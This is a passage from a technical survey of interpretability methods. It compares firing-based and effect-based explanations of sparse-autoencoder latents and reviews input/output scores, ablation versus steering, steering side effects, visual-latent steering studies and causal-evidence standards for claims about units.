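Activation is a better proxy than this if the output is more sensitive to the unit on inputs where the unit fires strongly, and a worse one if the output levels off, because the strongest activations then come with the lowest sensitivities. The earlier three-input example is an extreme case.

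A score based only on firing contains no information about the size or sign of g, so it can't distinguish neurons A and B.

### Scores for firing and scores for effect

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores, which suggests that units whose firing is easy to describe don't tend to have effects that are easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues had expected some latents to get low scores for firing because their effects explain their behaviour better, and they interpret the correlation as support for this. They give the "reputation" latent described earlier as an example.

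The correlation is too small to support the stronger claim that a clear firing pattern is a bad sign. It comes from latents in layer 32 of the 42 layers in Gemma 2 9B, so it may not hold for latents near the input. The two scores also rate different explanations of each latent. A more direct test would take many latents, write one explanation of each from its activations, and give that explanation both scores. This would show whether the explanations that best predict firing also best predict the result of steering.

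### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tried to separate latents that mainly respond to the input text (input features) from latents that mainly affect what the model outputs next (output features). They define a score for each type.

Both scores start from the latent's vector. Arad and colleagues project it onto the vocabulary, as in the VocabProj method described earlier, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores. Call this list ℓ. For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the latent and collect the token with the highest activation in each. If T is the set of these tokens, then

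input score = (number of tokens in T that are also in ℓ) / (number of tokens in T)

The score is 1 if the latent fires most strongly only on tokens that its own vector promotes.

For the output score, the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the researchers steer the latent. They increase its activation by ten times the activation of the most active latent at that point. They then find the token from ℓ that ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

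P = (1 − r/|V|)p

Here r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. Because vocabularies are large, the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any token near the top of the ranking, so the score is mostly the probability that steering gives to the best token on the list. Computing the score takes only one run of the model, since P is close to zero without steering.

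Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, using SAEs on the residual stream. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Latents in the layers between scored low on both. Across all layers, most latents scored near zero on at least one measure.

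A latent from layer 8 of the smaller model fires on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect on what the model wrote about a woman. When Arad and colleagues steered with it much more strongly, the model repeated the word "school", as if "primary" had come just before. A latent from layer 22 whose vector promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With the right amount of steering, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

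### What the two scores leave out

A latent with a low output score can still affect the output. The "primary" latent clearly did when the researchers pushed it hard enough, but it promoted the word that follows "primary" instead of "primary" itself. The score counts only tokens from ℓ, so it leaves out this effect. Many latents in early layers may work the same way, by adding information that later layers turn into a prediction.

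A latent can have an input score of zero even when both its firing and its effect are easy to describe. An example would be a latent that fires on "founded in" and promotes four-digit numbers. Such latents are probably common in late layers, because a language model predicts the next token. A latent that promotes "hair" is more useful just before the word appears, for instance on "her", than on "hair" itself.

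The input score is therefore best read as measuring whether the tokens that activate a latent match those it promotes directly. A low score is a reason not to treat the activating tokens as the promoted ones, but it isn't evidence that the activations are uninformative.

Some latents score fairly high on both measures, and their behaviour supports this reading. One in layer 18 fires on "contact", and that word tops its list of promoted tokens. When Arad and colleagues steered it, the model kept writing "lenses", which is lower on that list. A latent for "missions" similarly produced "statement". To check whether this pattern was general, they measured how often the tokens written under steering normally occur next to the latent's top token. For latents with high input scores, the two tended to occur together much more often than chance, whether or not the output score was high. This comparison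 covered only 100 to 200 token pairs per model.

For such latents, firing helps predict the effect if the researcher considers what usually follows the activating word. The explanation "the word *contact*" alone would lead the researcher to expect steering to make the model talk about contact, which is a predictable error.

### Choosing latents for steering

Arad and colleagues then tested whether output scores could identify useful latents. They steered each latent while the model continued 50 prompts for up to 20 tokens, and counted how many tokens from ℓ appeared in each continuation. The average count was between 0.5 and 0.6 for all latents, and between 1.1 and 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of latents at random made no significant difference.

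Much of this improvement comes from avoiding early layers. For latents from later layers alone, the average was already about 0.8 before the researchers used the output score. The test is also fairly similar to the score it is meant to validate, because both depend on the same 20 tokens. It shows that an effect on one neutral prompt usually carries over to other prompts, but it can't reveal latents with useful effects on tokens outside those 20.

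AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods by Wu and colleagues, is a more independent test. It pairs each concept with a latent and rates the steered text on whether the concept appears, how fluent the text is and how well it follows the instructions. Wu and colleagues found that SAEs were poor at steering. Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE experiment on an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2 9B, first with all the latents and then with only those above a minimum output score. ReFT-r1 in the table is Wu and colleagues' method, which needs data about the concept.

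| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain, but they measure it against Wu and colleagues' figures. Selecting latents by output score improved on their own results for all latents by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. In layer 31, repeating the experiment accounted for far more of the gain than the selection did. They suggest that their results for all latents may differ from Wu and colleagues' because they used a new sample of instructions or because the language model that judges the text is unstable.

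The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because filtering drops concepts whose latents have low output scores from the average, while the figures for ReFT-r1 and prompting cover all the concepts. The remaining concepts might be easier for any method. Selecting by output score does seem to help, but the filter may remove the latent for the particular concept someone needs to steer towards.

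### When firing can stand in for effect

Knowing where an SAE latent doesn't fire is often more informative about its effect than knowing where it does. If a latent has zero activation on an input, it adds nothing to the residual stream, so zero ablation changes nothing. An accurate description of when the latent fires can therefore rule out effects. If a latent never fires on recipes, for example, removing it won't affect how the model writes them. This reasoning doesn't work for neurons whose activations are rarely exactly zero, or for steering, which can give an inactive latent an effect.

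When a latent fires, its activation is most useful as a proxy for its effect in layers near the output. In the last layer of ResNet-50, the sensitivity is the same on every image, so a unit's contribution to a given class is exactly proportional to its average activation, and the researcher only has to look up the weight to find the contribution's size and sign. This relationship holds more roughly in the late layers of a language model, since little computation remains between them and the logits.

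Even when a unit's effect on a logit is steady, its effect on the model's answer can vary widely. Raising the logit of "war" by 1 increases its probability from 50% to 73%, but from 0.1% to only about 0.3%. Firing can therefore predict very well how much a unit adds to the logit of "war" while poorly predicting when the unit makes the model say it.

In earlier layers, a researcher can use gradients to check how much a chosen output's sensitivity to a unit varies across texts before relying on activations. If the gradient has the same sign and roughly the same size on nearly all the texts that make the unit fire, top-activating examples should be a good sample of the texts on which the unit matters for that output. If the gradient varies widely or changes sign, the explainer needs examples chosen by contribution. Gradients can miss some effects, so ablating the unit on a few of the texts is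 a useful check.

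## Which intervention should define a unit's effect

Ablating a unit is one way to measure its effect, but other interventions on the same unit can give very different results. A unit's effect has a definite value only after a researcher chooses an intervention, a set of inputs and an output to measure.

### Four interventions on one unit

Suppose a unit has an activation of 6 on some text and a mean activation of 5 over all texts. Its outgoing weight is 2, meaning here that raising its activation by 1 adds 2 to the logit of "war". Setting the activation to a new value v then changes the logit by

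2(v − 6)

| Intervention | New activation | Change in the logit | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −12 | How much does the unit add on this text, compared with being off? |
| Mean ablation | 5 | −2 | How much does its activation here matter, compared with its average? |
| Swap with another text | 1 | −10 | How much of the difference between the two texts passes through the unit? |
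| Steering | 30 | +48 | How much could the unit add if something drove it this high? |

Ablation removes what the unit is adding now, so it tests the model's present use of the unit, which matters for explaining an answer. Steering tests the unit's potential influence, which matters for choosing a unit to steer. On a second text, where the unit's activation is 0, zero ablation changes nothing but steering to 30 raises the logit by 60. In this example, the sizes of the two changes add up to 60 for any activation between 0 and 30, so ranking texts by the effect of steering reverses their ranking by the effect of ablation.

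The choice of inputs also matters, especially when a researcher averages over them. In this example, the average change from mean ablation over all texts is zero, because the changes on texts with activations above 5 cancel the changes on texts with activations below 5. The average change from zero ablation is −10. A researcher can avoid this cancellation by averaging the sizes of the changes, or by using a measure that is never negative, such as the KL divergence.

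The choice of output to measure can reverse the ranking of interventions by effect size. Suppose "war" leads "peace" by 8 logits on the original text, and the unit doesn't affect the "peace" logit. Zero ablation and the swap change the model's top answer to "peace". Mean ablation and steering leave it at "war", even though steering changes the "war" logit by far the most.

### Choosing the reference value

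As with attribution baselines, zero suits an SAE latent better than it suits a neuron. For a latent that fires very rarely, the choice between zero and the mean hardly matters, because the mean is close to zero. If its activation is 6 on one token in a thousand and zero on the rest, the mean is 0.006.

The mean isn't always a typical value. A unit that is at 0 on half of all texts and at 10 on the other half has a mean of 5, which it never reaches. Replacing the activation with its value on another text avoids this problem, but the result then depends on which text is used. If a unit is at 6 and adds twice its activation to the logit, a swap to 1 lowers the logit by 10, while a swap to 9 raises it by 6. A researcher can average over many random texts instead. With a linear output, the typical change (the root mean square) is then about 1.4 times as large as under mean ablation, because both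 the old and the new activation vary.

Random swaps show whether the unit's variation affects the model's output, but not which property of the texts the unit carries. A test of whether a unit carries the year should use two texts that differ in the year and as little else as possible.

### States that no text would produce

Suppose the unit never exceeds 12 on natural text, and a later neuron has the activation

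max(a − 20, 0)

where a is the unit's activation. The later neuron promotes "peace", but it never fires on natural text. Steering the unit to 30 gives it an activation of 10. A researcher who described the steered output might report correctly that the unit promotes "peace", although it never does so in normal use.

Ablation can also produce an unnatural state. If two units always fire together, removing one creates a combination that later layers have never received. Replacing the unit's value with its value on another natural input makes an unnatural state less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the surrounding activations still come from a different text.

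Strong steering can damage a model in ways mostly unrelated to the intended behaviour. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Mind the Performance Gap* using Auto Steer, Goodfire's tool that picks several SAE latents for a requested behaviour and sets their activations. They requested 14 behaviours, such as being funny or concise, while Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters answered 171 multiple-choice questions from the academic benchmark MMLU. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers for coherence and for the requested behaviour, each out of 5. Each cell gives the 8B result, then the 70B result.

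| Method | Accuracy | Coherence | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 64.1%, 85.5% | 4.6, 4.9 | 2.8, 3.1 |
| Request in the prompt | 66.2%, 86.9% | 4.6, 4.9 | 3.0, 3.1 |
| Auto Steer | 46.3%, 73.4% | 2.2, 3.9 | 3.3, 3.6 |
| Both | 52.9%, 79.0% | 2.5, 4.4 | 3.9, 3.3 |

Asking for the same behaviours in the prompt didn't lower accuracy, so the loss seems to come from steering rather than from the behaviours themselves. The worst case was steering the 8B model to be "educational", which reduced its accuracy to 24.7%, about what guessing among four options would give. Part of the loss may come from badly formatted responses, because Sprejer and colleagues counted a response without a readable answer as wrong.

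The experiment shows that a steered text can contain a lot that isn't specific to the unit. But Auto Steer changes several latents at once, so moderate steering of one unit might not do similar damage.

### Why some latents are easier to steer

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how strongly a latent needs steering before it changes the model's behaviour. They chose latents that fired more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, and looked for the smallest steering coefficient that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

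Khan and colleagues made the prediction using only the latents' vectors. For each latent, they calculated the neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between its vector and the 50 nearest vectors in the SAE. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, latents with denser neighbourhoods needed less steering, with a rank correlation of −0.546. The correlation was −0.288 in the same layer of Gemma-2 2B and about −0.2 in two layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-8B, there was almost no correlation among the latents that reached the threshold.

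Khan and colleagues attribute this to overlap between vectors. If two latents have vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 10 times one vector also adds 4 along the direction of the other. Steering one latent in a crowded region therefore pushes along many related directions. The neighbours of easily steered latents were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average direction of the refusal-related latents as the neighbours of hard-to-steer latents.

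This is a correlation for one behaviour, so it doesn't prove that the neighbours cause the effect. If they do, a steering test may measure the influence of a whole cluster when it is meant to measure that of one latent. Steering a neighbouring latent could reveal this problem, if "refusal" described the resulting output equally well. A control that steers in a random direction wouldn't, because a random direction has few close neighbours among the latents.

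The study also shows how unreliable measurements become at high strengths. Khan and colleagues discarded about 24% of the outputs at layer 20 as degenerate. Their keyword classifier for refusals agreed with an independent judge on 78% of sampled outputs overall, but on only 50% of those at the highest coefficient.

### Keeping the intervention realistic

The simplest defence is to keep the unit's activation within the range it reaches on natural text. In the example, steering to 12 instead of 30 adds 12 to the logit of "war" and leaves the later "peace" neuron inactive. Testing several steering strengths also helps, because an effect that appears only above the natural range is weak evidence about what the unit normally does.

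The same coefficient can be mild in one layer and destructive in another. Khan and colleagues found that coefficients that worked in layer 22 of Gemma-2 2B made the outputs collapse in layer 24, where they estimate that the same coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force. Matching the KL divergence between the normal and steered outputs across units, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues do, makes comparisons fairer.

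However, two units can need very different activations to shift the output equally. Suppose another unit is also at 6 and never exceeds 12, but has an outgoing weight of 0.02. To add the same 12 to the logit, a researcher would have to raise its activation to 606, about 50 times its natural maximum. How far each unit was pushed beyond its natural range is therefore worth reporting along with the matched divergence.

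The divergence also measures only the size of a shift. A new theme and broken grammar can produce the same value, so coherence needs a separate check. If incoherent outputs are discarded, the remaining ones may misrepresent what steering usually does, so the share discarded should appear beside the score.

### Describing visual latents by steering

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, used steering to describe SAE latents without any example images. They worked with vision-language models, in which an encoder turns an image into vectors and a language model answers questions about them. They gave the model a blank white image, added one latent's vector at every position in the encoder, and asked the language model to describe the highlighted element. Since the image was blank, the description had to come from the latent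 or the model's own expectations.

To score a description, they had an image generator draw pictures from it and compared the latent's activations on these pictures with its activations on random photographs. The AUROC is the chance that a generated picture activates the latent more than a random photograph does. Two controls used the same steering strength but replaced the latent's vector with either a random vector of the same length or the vector of a randomly chosen latent (the "permuted latent" in the table). The results cover 1,000 latents from the encoder of Gemma 3.

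| Description from | AUROC | Region overlap | Text–image similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating images | 0.740 | 0.206 | 0.190 |
| Steering | 0.691 | 0.204 | 0.186 |
| Both | 0.806 | 0.209 | 0.193 |
| Steering, random direction | 0.439 | 0.149 | 0.179 |
| Steering, permuted latent | 0.448 | 0.138 | 0.161 |

Region overlap compares the parts of an image that match the description with the parts where the latent fires. Text–image similarity uses CLIP, a model that compares text with pictures, on the regions where the latent fires.

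Some of these scores depend little on the latent. Steering in a random direction gave 96% of the text–image similarity and 73% of the region overlap that steering with the real latent gave. The AUROC distinguishes the real latent from a random direction much better. Its controls are slightly below 0.5, perhaps because generated pictures activate these latents a little less than photographs do, so 0.44 is a fairer baseline than 0.5.

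Ferrando and colleagues also ran the model on the blank image without steering. The two smaller versions of Gemma 3 described a white space, but the largest, which wrote the descriptions in the table, reported a stylized bird in flight. Any single description of a bird is therefore suspect unless the researcher compares it with the unsteered answer. A tendency to mention birds can't explain the gap between 0.691 and the controls, though, because it would affect the controls too.

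Steering sometimes avoided mistakes caused by what lay outside the active region in top-activating images. One description based on these images was of a bird on a branch amid blossoms, while steering produced a description of intertwining branches with small dark berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 latents for which the two methods' overlap scores differed most. In 125 cases for Gemma 3, the description from top-activating images mentioned an animal while the one from steering described a background. A heatmap marked the active region in these images, and when the researchers hid everything outside it, the number of such cases fell to 23. Better cropping would therefore remove much of the problem without steering.

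### Showing the effect as a picture

A picture can show differences that are hard to put into words. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, explain a visual latent by reconstructing an image with the latent suppressed and then amplified. For a latent defined on patches (small squares of the image), they change each selected patch vector h to

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

where z is the latent's activation on that patch, w is its vector, and γ is the factor by which they scale the activation. At γ = 1 nothing changes. They add only the difference to the original vector because rebuilding the whole vector with the SAE would introduce other errors. A separate decoder then turns the altered vectors into an image.

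For one latent, the top-activating photographs all contained pale tail feathers, but they could also have shared a tail pose or shown birds in flight. Amplifying the latent turned the tail white, which supports the colour explanation.

Gu and colleagues tested whether such pictures help a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, predict activations. For each of 1,000 latents, the judge picked which of two similar photographs activated the latent more, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the judge's accuracy in per cent for two image encoders, DINOv3 and then SigLIP 2, on photographs of birds (NABirds), cars and a broad range of objects (ImageNet).

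| Evidence given to the judge | NABirds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8, 59.8 | 61.5, 61.4 | 74.1, 71.1 |
| High-activation images | 66.3, 61.0 | 67.4, 65.5 | 74.7, 71.8 |
| High-activation images and reconstructions | 68.2, 63.8 | 68.4, 66.0 | 71.4, 72.3 |
| High- and low-activation images | 73.0, 67.9 | 73.2, 69.4 | 76.9, 73.5 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8, 69.2 | 74.3, 71.0 | 76.2, 73.9 |

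Adding reconstructions to the high- and low-activation images improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of eight comparisons, including two on a second set of birds. Adding low-activation images to the high-activation ones improved accuracy more, by 1.7 to 6.9 points, and required no intervention.

The reconstructions are also imperfect evidence about the latent. When Gu and colleagues changed patch latents, the monitored activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, compared with 87.0% for latents that describe the whole image. With these latents, steering directly along the gradient worked only up to about 1% of the size of the patch vectors. Beyond that, the image collapsed and the target activation fell. Steering along a combination of patch latents' vectors remained stable at much higher strengths.

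Both studies use interventions to create explanations but judge them by activation. Ferrando and colleagues' AUROC of 0.691 suggests that a latent often makes the language model describe the kind of thing that activates the latent. This result doesn't show that the description would predict the result of steering on an ordinary photograph.

### What a steering score depends on

Even a score that judges effects can be hard to interpret. Suppose a description passes the three-way matching test without guessing only if the steered texts show a clear effect, the description is right about it, and the judge recognizes the match. If each condition holds independently for 70% of units, all three hold for 34%, and lucky guesses on the rest bring the pass rate to 56%. That is close to the 56.5% that VocabProj descriptions reached on Gemma-2's residual-stream latents. But the rate would be the same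 if the descriptions and the judge were perfect and only 34% of units had a clear effect.

To separate these causes, a researcher can leave the description out. Paulo and Belrose did this for activations, using a test called intruder detection. A judge sees four texts that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and must pick out the one that doesn't. On 56 latents, humans were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A similar test could use four texts written while one unit was steered and a fifth written while a different unit was steered. If capable judges can't find the fifth text, the first unit probably has no effect that they could recognize from a description either.

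A steering score also depends on the judge. In Paulo and Belrose's test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human scores. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, so its low scores would reflect the judge more than the latents. Changing the judge while keeping the texts and descriptions fixed shows how much the judge affects the score.

Other controls each replace one part of the test:

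| Control | What a high score in the control would suggest |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the descriptions among units | The descriptions are too vague, or the judge isn't using them |
| Steer in a random direction at the same strength | Any disturbance of that size would produce the result |
| Steer an unrelated unit | The result isn't specific to the chosen unit |
| Steer a unit with a similar vector | The description fits a cluster of units |
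| Don't intervene | The prompt or the model's expectations produce the result |

### Matching a claim to its evidence

Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy helps decide which evidence a claim needs by distinguishing associations, interventions and counterfactuals. An association, such as what a symptom reveals about a disease, is the weakest of the three. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates interventions by asking whether taking aspirin will cure a headache, and counterfactuals by asking whether the aspirin was what stopped it.

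Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the hierarchy to claims about neural networks and argue that evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher level. An explanation's success at predicting firing is associational evidence, even if its wording suggests a causal role. Ablation and steering are interventions, which support claims about the average effect of a particular change on the tested prompts. Steering towards refusal therefore shows that a direction can control refusal, but not that the model normally uses that direction to decide whether to refuse.

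In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The count depends partly on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use without meaning to make a causal claim.

A researcher can test a counterfactual claim about one unit on one text by rerunning the model on the same text with that unit's activation changed. If the answer changes from "war" to "peace", the model would have answered differently with the unit at that value. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for this case. The researcher must still specify what stays fixed, as they require, because the answer may depend on whether backup units can respond.

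Claims about concepts are harder to establish. To show that the model would have answered differently if it hadn't recognized a year, a researcher needs an intervention that removes only the recognition of the year.

The table applies this approach to explanations of single units.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The unit fires on years | Activations on texts that can reveal both missed and false predictions | Whether it affects the output |
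| The model uses the unit on these texts | Ablation on those texts, with a stated reference value | What information the unit carries |
| The unit carries the year to the answer | Swaps between inputs that differ only in the year | Whether other units carry it too |
| The unit can make the model write about war | Steering at moderate strengths, with controls | Whether it does so at normal activations |
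| The model would not have written "war" here without the unit | A rerun on this text with the unit ablated | Whether this holds for other texts |
| Only this unit has this role | Tests that rule out other units and combinations | Possible alternatives outside the tests |

An explanation can combine several of these claims. For example, "The unit promotes war in business settings" covers when the unit fires, what it promotes, and that it does so at its normal activations. Steering the model from a neutral opening such as "I think" tests only whether the unit can make words such as "war" more likely. Testing the whole explanation also requires comparing the unit's activations on business and other texts, and ablating the unit on the business texts to see whether those words become less likely.
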